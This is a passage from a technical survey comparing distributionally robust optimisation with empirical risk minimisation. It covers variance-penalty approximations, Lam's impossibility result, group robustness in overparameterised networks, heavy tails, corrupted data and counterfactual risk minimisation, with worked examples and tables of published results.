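$$\ell(x,\xi)=\tfrac12\|x-v\|^2+\xi^\top(x-v),$$

where $v$ is a fixed point and each coordinate of $\xi$ is $-B$ or $B$ with equal probability. The expected loss is $\tfrac12\|x-v\|^2$, and at $x=v$ the loss is zero for every $\xi$. Over 1,200 repetitions with $B=1$ and 100 observations, the average excess loss was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust decision. With 1,000 observations it was 0.0042 for ERM and less than $10^{-16}$ for the robust decision. (The set-up implies $25/n$ for ERM, about six times the printed figures, so the comparison is more reliable than the levels.)

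The robust decision equals $v$ because the standard deviation of the loss is $B\|x-v\|$, which has a sharp point at $v$, like the tip of a cone. Moving a distance $t$ away from $v$ lowers the sample mean by at most about $tB\sqrt{50/n}$ but raises the penalty by about $tB\sqrt{2\rho/n}$. If $\rho$ is above 25, moving away from $v$ therefore increases the sum of the two, and Duchi and Namkoong used a $\rho$ of about 714 for 1,000 observations. With 100 observations, the radius $\rho/n$ was about 6, which is too large for the standard-deviation formula, and the robust decision missed $v$ slightly. They describe the simulation as a simple setting that favours their method.

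If the loss also includes a random cost that the decision cannot affect, the standard deviation loses its sharp point and becomes a smooth function of $x$. ERM's choice stays the same, but the robust method loses nearly all of its advantage.

### The shift in smooth problems

Suppose now that the loss is smooth in the decision and has a positive variance at the best decision $x^*$, which is not at the edge of the allowed set. With a χ² ball of radius $\rho/n$, the robust objective near $x^*$ is eventually the sample mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho/n}$ sample standard deviations. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at $x^*$, and let $b$ be the gradient of the loss's standard deviation there,

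$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\nabla\ell,\ell)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\ell]}}.$$

The gradient of the robust objective is zero at the robust decision $\hat x$. Expanding it around $x^*$ gives

$$0\approx\nabla\bar\ell(x^*)+H(\hat x-x^*)+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;b,$$

and therefore

$$\hat x-x^*\approx-H^{-1}\nabla\bar\ell(x^*)-\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The term with $\nabla\bar\ell(x^*)$ is the error of ERM, which averages to zero and is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The robust decision has the same random error plus a systematic shift of the same order towards decisions with less variable losses.

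Duchi and Namkoong's theorem gives the shift, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, as $-\sqrt{2\rho}\,b$ in both the journal version and the version they posted earlier. This formula omits the inverse of $H$, which multiplies every term in the second-to-last step of the proof but is missing from the last line. The units also show that the inverse belongs there, because $b$ is a change in loss per unit of decision and so cannot itself be a change in the decision. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, includes the inverse for general smooth divergences, although the printed formula lacks a factor of $\sqrt2$ implied by the paper's own expansion.

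The excess loss near $x^*$ is $\tfrac12(\hat x-x^*)^\top H(\hat x-x^*)$. Averaging over samples removes the product of the random error and the shift, which leaves

$$\frac1{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)+\frac{\rho}{n}\,b^\top H^{-1}b,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of $\nabla\ell$ at $x^*$ and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is ERM's average excess loss and the second is the cost of the shift. Because $b$ is a covariance with the loss divided by the loss's standard deviation, $b^\top H^{-1}b$ can never exceed $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$. The shift therefore costs at most $2\rho$ times ERM's own excess loss.

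For example, suppose we forecast an exponentially distributed quantity with mean 1, using the squared error. The best forecast is 1, and its loss has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.83. The formula gives an upward shift of $\sqrt{\rho/n}$, because the largest errors come from the long upper tail. With 100 observations and $\rho=1.353$, the shift is 0.116, larger than the sample average's standard error of 0.1. The average excess loss rises from 0.0100 for ERM to 0.0235 for the robust forecast, while the standard deviation of the loss falls by about 6 per cent.

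Duchi and Namkoong found that the shift is zero in textbook linear regression. Suppose $y=\beta^{*\top}z+e$, where the noise $e$ is normally distributed and independent of the features $z$. At the true coefficients, half the squared error is $\tfrac12e^2$ and its gradient is $-e\,z$. Their covariance is $-\tfrac12E[z]\,E[e^3]$, which is zero because the noise is symmetric. To first order, then, a small change in the coefficients does not affect the variance of the loss, so the penalty does not shift them.

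If the noise is skewed but independent of the features, the shift is not zero, but only the intercept moves if the regression includes one. The slopes can move if the model is wrong, for example if the true relationship is curved, because the size of the errors then depends on the features.

### Lam's impossibility result

Lam extends this comparison from χ² balls to any family of methods with a setting $\lambda$, where $\lambda=0$ gives ERM and a small $\lambda$ moves the decision by about $\lambda K$ for some fixed vector $K$. For a divergence ball, $\lambda$ is the square root of the radius. Lam also applies the result to penalties on the size of the decision, order-1 Wasserstein balls with convex losses, and methods that estimate a parametric model, including Bayesian ones.

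By the theorem, ERM's excess loss is at least as good as that of any such method in the sense of second-order stochastic dominance. For losses, this means that $E[u(\text{excess loss})]$ is no larger under ERM for every convex, nondecreasing function $u$. This covers the average, the average square, and any other criterion that gives extra weight to large excess losses. The result holds in the limit of large samples, whatever rule we use to shrink $\lambda$ to zero.

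There are only three ways in which $\lambda$ can shrink. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the shift is too small to matter and the method matches ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the shift is larger than ERM's random error and the excess loss is of a larger order than ERM's. If $\lambda\approx a/\sqrt n$, then $n$ times the excess loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12Y^\top HY+\tfrac12a^2K^\top HK+a\,K^\top HY,$$

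where $Y$ is a normal vector with mean zero that describes ERM's error. The first term is ERM's excess loss. The second is positive. The third averages to zero even when we know the value of the first, because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely and give the same value of $Y^\top HY$. Compared with ERM, such a method therefore has a higher average excess loss and extra noise on top. For the exponential forecast with $\rho=1.353$, the mean of $n$ times the excess loss rises from 1 to 2.35 and its variance rises from 2 to 7.4.

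Lam's conditions exclude the successes described above. In the median problem, the loss is not smooth and the problem becomes harder as $n$ grows. If we fix $p$ at 0.1, ERM chooses the wrong median in only about one in a thousand samples of 1,000 observations, so the robust decision can hardly improve on it. In Duchi and Namkoong's simulation, the loss is smooth but its standard deviation is not differentiable at the best decision, and the robust decision does beat ERM at order $1/n$. The theorem also assumes that the number of decision variables is fixed and small relative to $n$. It does not compare the two methods when the shift is zero, as in well-specified regression.

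Ridge regression can have a lower expected squared error than least squares. Lam reconciles this with the result by noting that the gain is of order $1/n^2$, whereas ERM's excess loss is of order $1/n$. The penalty also adds a random term of order $1/n^{3/2}$, which Lam says "washes away this gain". That seems too strong, because the random term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with ERM's excess loss, so it adds only about $1/n^2$ to the standard deviation of the excess loss, the same order as the gain. Either way, the penalty has a negligible effect in large samples with few variables.

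### Optimistic sets

Moderate samples can still leave room for a small improvement, but it may require the opposite of robustness. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) studies the problem with a penalty on divergence and lets the parameter $\delta$ become negative. The decision is then optimised for a favourable distribution instead of the worst one, still with a penalty on divergence. When $\delta$ is negative and close to zero, this optimistic decision approximately minimises the mean loss minus a multiple of the variance.

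The expected loss on new data has two parts. The first is the expected loss of the decision the method would choose if it knew the true distribution. The second is the extra loss, of order $1/n$, caused by the decision varying from sample to sample. A small $\delta$ of either sign raises the first part by an amount of order $\delta^2$, because the expected loss is flat at its minimum. It changes the second by an amount proportional to $\delta/n$, which can be positive or negative. Unless that change is zero, a small enough $\delta$ of the right sign therefore beats ERM. The best $\delta$ is of order $1/n$, and the gain is of order $1/n^2$.

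In the exponential example we can work out the sign. For a small $\delta$ the χ² forecast is approximately the sample average plus $\delta$ times the sample's third central moment. If the quantity has variance $\sigma^2$ and third and fourth central moments $\mu_3$ and $\mu_4$, the average excess loss is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{2\delta(\mu_4-3\sigma^4)}{n}+\delta^2\mu_3^2,$$

which equals $1/n+12\delta/n+4\delta^2$ for the exponential distribution. Every positive $\delta$ makes the forecast worse, and the best value is $-1.5/n$. An unusually large observation raises both the average and the third moment, so subtracting a little of the third moment partly corrects the average. For a skewed distribution with light tails, where $\mu_4$ is below $3\sigma^4$, a slightly robust forecast is better than ERM.

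With 1,000 observations, the optimistic forecast lowers the average excess loss of 0.001 by only about 0.9 per cent. This reduces the total expected loss, which is about 1, by 0.000009, while the variance of the loss rises by about 0.3 per cent. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, for small $\delta$, optimistic decisions are always more sensitive than ERM to errors in the distribution and robust ones are less sensitive, with sensitivity measured on the sample.

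They illustrate this with a shop that buys a product for 9 and sells it for 10. Demand is usually a little above 250 units but falls well below that in one case in ten. Across 5,000 samples of 30 demands, ERM earned an expected profit of 189 and every robust order earned less. The best optimistic order earned 193, with a much higher variance. (Under the stated demand distribution no order can earn more than about 191 on average, so these levels must include some simulation error.)

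The right $\delta$ also has to be estimated. When Gotoh and colleagues tested the bootstrap on 500 samples, it gave the correct sign of $\delta$ in 49 per cent of samples of 15 demands, no better than chance, and in 88 per cent of samples of 30. A shop that mistakenly chose an optimistic order would lose a little expected profit and become more exposed to errors in its demand distribution.

Lam's paper appeared one day after the first version of Gotoh and colleagues' paper, and the two groups worked independently. Gotoh and colleagues see no inconsistency between the results, because an improvement of order $1/n^2$ becomes negligible relative to ERM's excess loss as $n$ grows. They note that Lam's expansion omits the effect of $\delta$ on the variance of the decision, which is the main source of their improvement, but they expect the impossibility result to hold with that effect included.

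In their 2026 paper on robustness measures, Gotoh and colleagues still write that robust optimisation is not guaranteed to have a lower expected loss than ERM on new data, and that any improvement is likely to be small. They argue for robust optimisation because of its lower sensitivity. The 2021 paper adds that even modest improvements over ERM may have decided whether some papers were published. If so, published comparisons probably favour the robust method.

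### Tests on real data

Some of the early evidence for the method comes from Duchi and Namkoong's two experiments with real data. Both involve classification with tens of thousands of features, which is far from the setting of Lam's theorem, where there are few variables and many observations.

In one experiment, the task is to predict whether the HIV-1 protease, an enzyme of the virus, will cut a given string of amino acids. The data contain 6,590 cases with 50,960 features each, and the enzyme cuts the string in 1,360 of them. For each of 50 random splits, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss on nine tenths of the cases and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average test results. Every classifier in the table was trained with a limit on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

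| $\rho$ | Radius $\rho/n$ | Logistic loss | All errors | Errors on cut strings | Errors on uncut strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The error rate fell, mostly because the robust classifiers recognised more of the rare cut strings. But both methods try to minimise expected logistic loss, and ERM's loss on the test cases was lower than the robust method's at every radius. At the largest radius, the robust method's loss was 78 per cent higher. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain why the errors fell while the loss rose. A likely reason is that the robust method gives more weight to examples with high losses, which are disproportionately cut strings. This moves the boundary between the classes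 in a way that reduces errors but makes the predicted probabilities less accurate.

The largest improvement came at a radius of 1.7, where the ball is no longer small and the method comes closer to minimising the average loss over the hardest examples. A small ball with a radius of 0.017 still cut the error rate by 0.47 percentage points, about two thirds of the total reduction. On a test set of 659 cases that is about three fewer mistakes, and Duchi and Namkoong note that the results varied considerably between splits.

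They also compared the robust method with limits on the size of the coefficients. Tight limits did badly, while the robust method had a low error rate at every $\rho$. They did not compare it with simpler ways of helping the rare class, such as giving its examples more weight or lowering the threshold for predicting a cut, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on using an uncertainty set.

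The other experiment uses the Reuters corpus of 804,414 news articles, each represented by which of 47,236 words it contains. Each article belongs to one or more of four categories, and the rarest is economics, with about 15 per cent of the articles. The training set is a tenth of the articles, and the test set is the rest. Recall is the share of a category's articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the articles it assigns to the category that belong there.

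| $\rho$ | Radius $\rho/n$ | Economics recall | Economics precision | Overall recall | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 67.6% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 70.4% | 87.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 76.8% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 93.1% | 91.2% |

Economics recall rose from 67.6 to 76.8 per cent, again at a radius above 1, and a radius of 0.12 gave about half of that gain. This evidence is stronger than the HIV-1 result because the test set is much larger and overall recall and precision both improved. At a radius of 12, the classifier wrongly assigned many more articles to economics, and overall precision fell below ERM's. The average logistic loss again rose with the radius.

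Neither experiment repeated the small gain in the average loss itself that Gotoh and colleagues found on the breast cancer data.

### A more recent comparison with outliers

Jin and colleagues compare ERM and the KL ball with their own method, which penalises half the average absolute difference between two independent losses, known as the Gini mean difference or maxiance. Because the differences are not squared, a few very large losses affect this measure of spread much less than they affect the standard deviation.

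In their median problem, this method came within 0.01 of the true value in 86 of 100 trials, compared with 50 for the KL ball. They then added 300 to a random 0.9 per cent of the observations, which leaves the true median at 0. With this corrupted data, the KL ball succeeded in 22 trials, the same as ERM, and their method in 84. The KL ball did worse because the corrupted observations had the largest losses, so its worst-case distribution gave them the most extra weight.

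Jin and colleagues' portfolio example contains no corrupted data. The cost of asset 1 is uniform between 6 and 8, but with probability 0.05 it is 26 higher. The cost of asset 2 is uniform between 0.4 and 16.4. Asset 1 costs slightly less on average, 8.3 against 8.4, so putting everything in asset 1 minimises the expected cost. Asset 1 has a larger standard deviation, 5.7 against 4.6, but a smaller Gini mean difference, about 1.5 against 2.7. They drew 100 samples of each size and recorded the average share that each method put in asset 1.

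| Observations | ERM | KL ball | Gini penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 39% | 65% |
| 200 | 51% | 38% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 45% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 79% | 50% | 85% |

The KL ball had a higher expected cost than ERM at every sample size, because the standard-deviation penalty pulls the portfolio towards the lowest-variance mixture, which holds about 40 per cent of asset 1. But the difference is small, about 0.03 on a cost of 8.3 with 2,000 observations. An investor who fears the one-in-twenty chance of paying an extra 26 might accept that increase. The Gini penalty would steer the same investor towards the asset with the rare large cost.

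## When does the variance interpretation break down?

The standard-deviation formula no longer gives the worst case at radii above 1, where the largest gains on the HIV-1 and Reuters data occurred. At a fixed radius of that size, the robust objective measures the upper tail of the losses instead of their spread. The variance interpretation also fails when a model fits every training example, when the loss only counts mistakes, and when a few losses are very large.

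### A radius that does not shrink

A radius of $\rho/n$ suits a decision-maker who worries only about sampling error. Someone who expects the population itself to change has no reason to shrink the set as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study this case, with a fixed radius $r$, in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

For a χ² ball the worst case has a simple dual. Every distribution in the ball has a non-negative likelihood ratio $L$ with mean 1 and $E_P[L^2]\le1+2r$. For any number $\eta$,

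$$E_Q[\ell]=\eta+E_P[L(\ell-\eta)]\le\eta+E_P[L(\ell-\eta)_+]\le\eta+\sqrt{1+2r}\,\sqrt{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}.$$

The first inequality replaces negative values of $\ell-\eta$ by zero, and the second is Cauchy–Schwarz. Both become equalities if $L$ is proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$ and uses up the whole radius. The best $\eta$ achieves this, so

$$\sup_{D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}E_Q[\ell]=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2r}\,\sqrt{E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}\right\}.$$

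(At very large radii, when all the weight is on the largest loss, the formula holds as a limit.)

For the losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 at $r=1$, the best $\eta$ is about 2.21, so the losses of 1 and 2 get no weight in the worst case. If both fell to zero, the worst-case expected loss would still be 8.43, but the mean plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations would rise from 8.47 to 8.58.

The standard-deviation formula is the special case in which the threshold $\eta$ is below every loss. The second moment is then the variance plus $(E_P[\ell]-\eta)^2$, and the best threshold is $\sqrt{1/(2r)}$ standard deviations below the mean. With $r=\rho/n$, the best threshold falls as $n$ grows, and for bounded losses it eventually drops below all of them. With a fixed $r$, it converges, and if its limit is inside the range of the losses, more data will never make the formula exact.

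A fixed radius also increases the computation needed to solve the problem. Levy and colleagues need on the order of $r/\epsilon^3$ gradient evaluations to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum of the χ² problem, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for ERM, although neither number depends on the sample size.

The robust decision can be the same as the ordinary one. Duchi and Namkoong point out that if a linear regression model is correct and the noise has a symmetric distribution with a single peak for every value of the features, the true coefficients minimise the probability that the error exceeds any given size. They are therefore optimal for every divergence and every radius, though the robust estimate of them may be less precise than the least-squares estimate.

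### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

A fixed radius can protect people whom a system serves badly, even if nobody knows who they are. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of users belongs to such a group. No outcome can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in the group as in the whole population $P$. The group's likelihood ratio $L$ is therefore at most $1/\alpha$, and $E_P[L^2]$, which is the average of $L$ within the group, is also at most $1/\alpha$. So the group's distribution lies in the χ² ball with

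$$1+2r=\frac1\alpha .$$

For a group with a one-tenth share, $r=4.5$. The worst-case loss over this ball is at least the average loss of every group that size or larger.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this kind with a larger ball. For $\alpha=0.1$, the factor $\sqrt{1+2r}$ is 3.2 by the argument above and 12.8 by the paper's formula. Part of the gap comes from a cruder bound on the divergence, and the rest comes from defining χ² without the factor ½ but using the dual for χ² with it. The paper's bound is still valid but more conservative than necessary.

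One of their examples is estimating a median for two groups, with nine tenths of the people near −1 and one tenth near 1. If everyone is exactly at −1 or 1 and the loss is the absolute error, ERM chooses −1, which gives the minority a loss of 2. With a χ² ball of radius at least 0.89, the opponent can raise the minority's weight above one half, and the robust choice is then 0, where both groups have a loss of 1.

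The bound can be loose if losses vary a lot within groups. Suppose the minority, a tenth of the population, always loses 2, while one in nine of the majority loses 9 and the others lose nothing. The worst case over the ball with $r=4.5$ is then 9 rather than 2, because the majority members who lose 9 also make up a tenth of the population. Minimising the worst case would help the majority, whose average loss is 1, rather than the minority. Duchi and Namkoong also consider the likelihood cap, whose worst case is the CVaR at level $\alpha$. This bound is generally tighter, but in this example it is also 9.

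Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned that people who get poor results stop using a service, so the next model has fewer examples from their group and serves them even worse. To test this, they trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English and had 1,000 online workers try them. Running this feedback loop on live users would have been too expensive, so they simulated how the user base would evolve, fitting the simulation to the workers' answers. In the simulation, the robust method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention in the majority fell slightly.

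Duchi and Namkoong's simulations show that this protection can increase average loss. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true boundary between the classes. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary did not move, and the most conservative method had the lowest when it moved far.

### Models that fit every training example

If a model's average loss on $n$ training examples is $\epsilon$ and no loss is negative, no single loss can exceed $n\epsilon$. The standard deviation is then at most $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$, and no reweighting can raise the expected loss above $n\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ falls to zero, so do the mean, the penalty and the worst case. A model with zero training loss therefore minimises the robust objective for every divergence and every radius. (A Wasserstein ball still matters, because moving the examples can raise the loss.)

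Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their uncertainty set contained all mixtures of predefined groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, so the worst-case loss was the highest average loss of any group. They used bird photographs (Waterbirds), celebrity faces (CelebA) and sentence pairs (MultiNLI). The table gives the worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

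| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| | Group-robust | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| | Group-robust | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Stopped early | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| | Group-robust | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, ERM and the robust method both classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group, and on two of the three data sets the robust method did almost no better than ERM. Waterbirds was an exception, possibly because perfect accuracy still leaves small losses that affect training. With a strong penalty or early stopping, no model could fit all the training examples. ERM then fitted the rare groups poorly, while the robust method continued to fit them but lost one to three points of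 average test accuracy. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights have no lasting effect. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters. The parameters therefore always equal their starting point plus some linear combination of these $n$ vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all $n$ examples. Any method whose training loss reaches zero must end at the corresponding parameters, whatever weights it used and however they changed during training.

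The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the difference from ERM vanishes as the width grows. A penalty on the size of the parameters changes this only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss can still fall below $\epsilon$ with the penalty, the predictions differ from ERM's by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$.

With the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, again whatever the weights. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(m-\log w)}$. The weight shifts the margin by a constant, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like $m^{-a}$, the weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor, so its effect persists. Zhai and colleagues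 cite such a loss as one remedy, along with loss functions that enforce wider margins for small groups.

Their theory assumes training without early stopping. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples of two and 10 of the others. Under ERM, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all four about equally well by step 70. In the paper's simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the size of the corresponding component of the label matrix. This component is about $\sqrt{R}$ times larger for common classes, where $R$ is the ratio of class sizes. Reweighting equalises the learning speeds but leaves the end point unchanged,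 which explains why it helps only if training stops early.

Another way to avoid a perfect fit is to keep a large trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed two classes with normally distributed features and the squared loss. If the rare class makes up a share $\pi$ of the examples and there are $\delta$ parameters per example, the weight on the rare class that equalises the error rates is

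$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

For $\pi=0.2$, the usual rule sets the weight to the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4. The formula gives 7 when $\delta=0.2$ and 13 when $\delta=0.3$. When $\delta$ is 0.4 or more, no weight is large enough. In tests on photographs, the best weight also grew with the number of parameters per example.

### Counting mistakes

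The zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A classifier with error rate $p$ has a mean loss of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so its χ² worst case is

$$\min\left\{1,\;p+\sqrt{2r\,p(1-p)}\right\}.$$

When the error rate $p$ is below $\tfrac12$, the mean and the standard deviation rise together, so the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest worst case. The two rankings can also agree at higher error rates. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for any φ-divergence, ranking classifiers by worst case gives the same order as ranking them by error rate, as long as the worst case is below 1.

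The opponent gains nothing by treating one mistake differently from another, so it only has to choose the total probability $q$ of a mistake. Reaching a given $q$ above $p$ takes less divergence when $p$ is higher, so the largest $q$ within the radius rises with $p$.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority. One diagnostic rule makes 50 mistakes, all in the minority, and another makes 5 in the minority and 45 among the rest. Both have an error rate of 5 per cent, so they also have the same worst-case error rate over a divergence ball. If the first rule made one mistake fewer, it would score better on the robust criterion. Hu and colleagues warn that tuning a model with this criterion will select the lowest ordinary error rate.

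In practice, classifiers learn by minimising a convex surrogate such as the logistic loss. Two classifiers with the same error rate can have very different logistic losses, so the robust objective does change the result. Hu and colleagues show that a stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. For a χ² ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$, and the steeper loss is $\tfrac12(\ell-\eta)_+^2$. With a KL penalty at $\delta=1$, robust optimisation minimises the average of $e^{\ell}$. For the logistic loss $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$, this is $1+e^{-m}$, so the method is equivalent to ERM with the exponential loss.

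Under mild conditions the steeper loss is a valid surrogate for the error rate, so with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any classifier, it leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. But with a restricted model, the extra weight on badly classified examples moves the decision boundary. That can help a rare class, as on the HIV-1 data, but it makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

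Hu and colleagues recommend allowing the opponent to change only the weights of whole groups. With a χ² ball of small radius $r$, the objective is then the error rate plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times the standard deviation of the error rate between groups. This standard deviation is 0.15 for the diagnostic rule that makes all its mistakes in the minority, and zero for the other rule. At $r=0.05$ the objective is therefore 0.097 for the first rule and 0.05 for the second.

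The group version needs someone to define the groups, and it can raise the ordinary error rate. On a letter-recognition data set with the classes as groups, its ordinary error rate was 19.3 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for ERM. It reduced the worst-case error when class frequencies could shift from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent, while reweighting individual examples reduced that error only to 34.7 per cent.

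### Heavy tails

If the loss has infinite variance, the χ² worst case is infinite for every positive radius, because no threshold $\eta$ makes the expectation $E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$ in the dual finite. For example, a loss that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$ for every $t\ge1$ has infinite variance but a mean of 3, so ERM is still a sensible method.

A sample always has a finite variance, and the formula may be exact for that sample. But the sample standard deviation keeps growing with $n$ instead of converging, and the error of the sample mean, measured in standard errors, does not approach a normal distribution. The usual multipliers, such as 1.645 for a one-sided 95 per cent bound, are then no longer justified.

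Some other divergences give a finite worst case for the loss above. Duchi and Namkoong show that if $\varphi(t)$ grows like $t^k$, with $k>1$, the loss needs a finite moment of order $k/(k-1)$. That order is 2 for χ² and 4/3 for $k=4$, and the loss above has a finite moment of order 4/3. With $k=4$ and a small ball, however, the excess of the worst case over the mean shrinks more slowly than $\sqrt r$, so it is not $\sqrt r$ times a multiple of any standard deviation.

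Divergences with $k$ below 2 allow larger departures from $P$ and need more data. For $k=1.5$ the error in estimating the worst case falls as $n^{-1/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as many observations, instead of four times as many. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

### Corrupted data

One bad record can use up almost the entire divergence budget. Suppose 50 of 100 losses are 0 and 50 are 2. With a budget of $r=0.05$, the worst-case distribution raises the weight on each loss of 2 by 32 per cent, and the worst-case expected loss is 1.32. Now suppose a misplaced decimal point in one record raises its loss from 2 to 100. The weight on that record rises from 0.01 to 0.041, which uses 98 per cent of the budget, and the weights on the other 2s hardly change. The worst-case expected loss becomes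 5.11, and the bad record contributes 4.1 of that.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that a set of corrupted records with high losses can easily look like a badly served minority, and they leave open whether a method could protect the minority while ignoring the corrupted records.

The term "distributional robustness" originally had almost the opposite meaning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to the statistician Peter Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that resist outliers. A standard assumption in robust statistics is that most of the data come from the true distribution and a small fraction from an arbitrary one.

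The simplest way to combine the two aims is to discard the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses and then take the worst case over a ball around the rest. DORO, which Zhai and colleagues mention as a variant of distributionally robust optimisation, takes this approach. In the example, discarding 1 per cent of the data removes the bad record and lowers the worst case to 1.31.

If the loss of 100 is genuine, however, the trimmed worst case is below the true average of 1.98, so it is no longer an upper bound on the expected loss. Any real group smaller than $\epsilon$ can also lose its protection. The objective is no longer convex, because the discarded records depend on the decision, and the user must choose $\epsilon$ as well as the radius.

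Another, optimistic approach plans for a favourable distribution instead of the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues note that this recovers many of the estimators of robust statistics. With a KL penalty of $1/\delta$ per unit of divergence, the weight on an observation falls exponentially with its loss, in proportion to $e^{-\delta\ell}$. In the forecasting problem with observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, where ERM forecasts 4, the optimistic method with $\delta=0.1$ forecasts about 2.5, because it gives the 10 almost no weight. Its objective has another local minimum near 9.7, where it treats the other four observations as the outliers, so a downhill search may end there instead. If the 10 is a recording error, 2.5 is the sensible forecast. If it is genuine, the method has ignored a fifth of the data, and we cannot tell which from the five numbers alone.

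## How is the equivalence used when learning from logged decisions and learned rewards?

In the problems so far, each past observation gave the loss of every possible decision. For example, a year's asset returns show what any portfolio would have earned. Many records are less complete, such as a website's log that shows whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement that appeared, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another one. Using this log to learn a better rule for choosing advertisements requires estimating the results of choices that the old rule seldom made, and some of these estimates are far noisier than others.

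### Reweighting the log

A rule that picks an action for each case, possibly at random, is a policy. Suppose the old policy met case $z_i$, took action $a_i$ with probability $p_i$ and incurred loss $\ell_i$, and that the log contains all four. We can then estimate the expected loss of a new policy $\pi$ by

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\,|\,z_i)}{p_i}.$$

A record counts double if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action. The estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

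Suppose a website shows advertisement A to 99 per cent of visitors and B to 1 per cent, at random. The true click rates are 5 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B, a click counts as a loss of −1, and the log covers 1,000 visitors. When the log is used to evaluate the policy of always showing B, each click on B has a weight of 100 and the records of A have zero weight. Each click on B therefore adds 10 percentage points to B's estimated click rate. B receives 0.4 clicks on average, so the estimate averages the correct 4 per cent, but in any one log it can only be 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. B gets at least one click in 33 per cent of logs. A's estimate stays close to 5 per cent, so in nearly all of these logs always showing B has the lowest estimated loss, although B is the worse advertisement. With ten advertisements like B, at least one would have an estimated click rate about twice A's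 or higher in 98 per cent of logs.

### Counterfactual risk minimisation

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, add the estimate's own standard error to the objective:

$$\min_\pi\;\hat R(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{s^2(\pi)}{n}},$$

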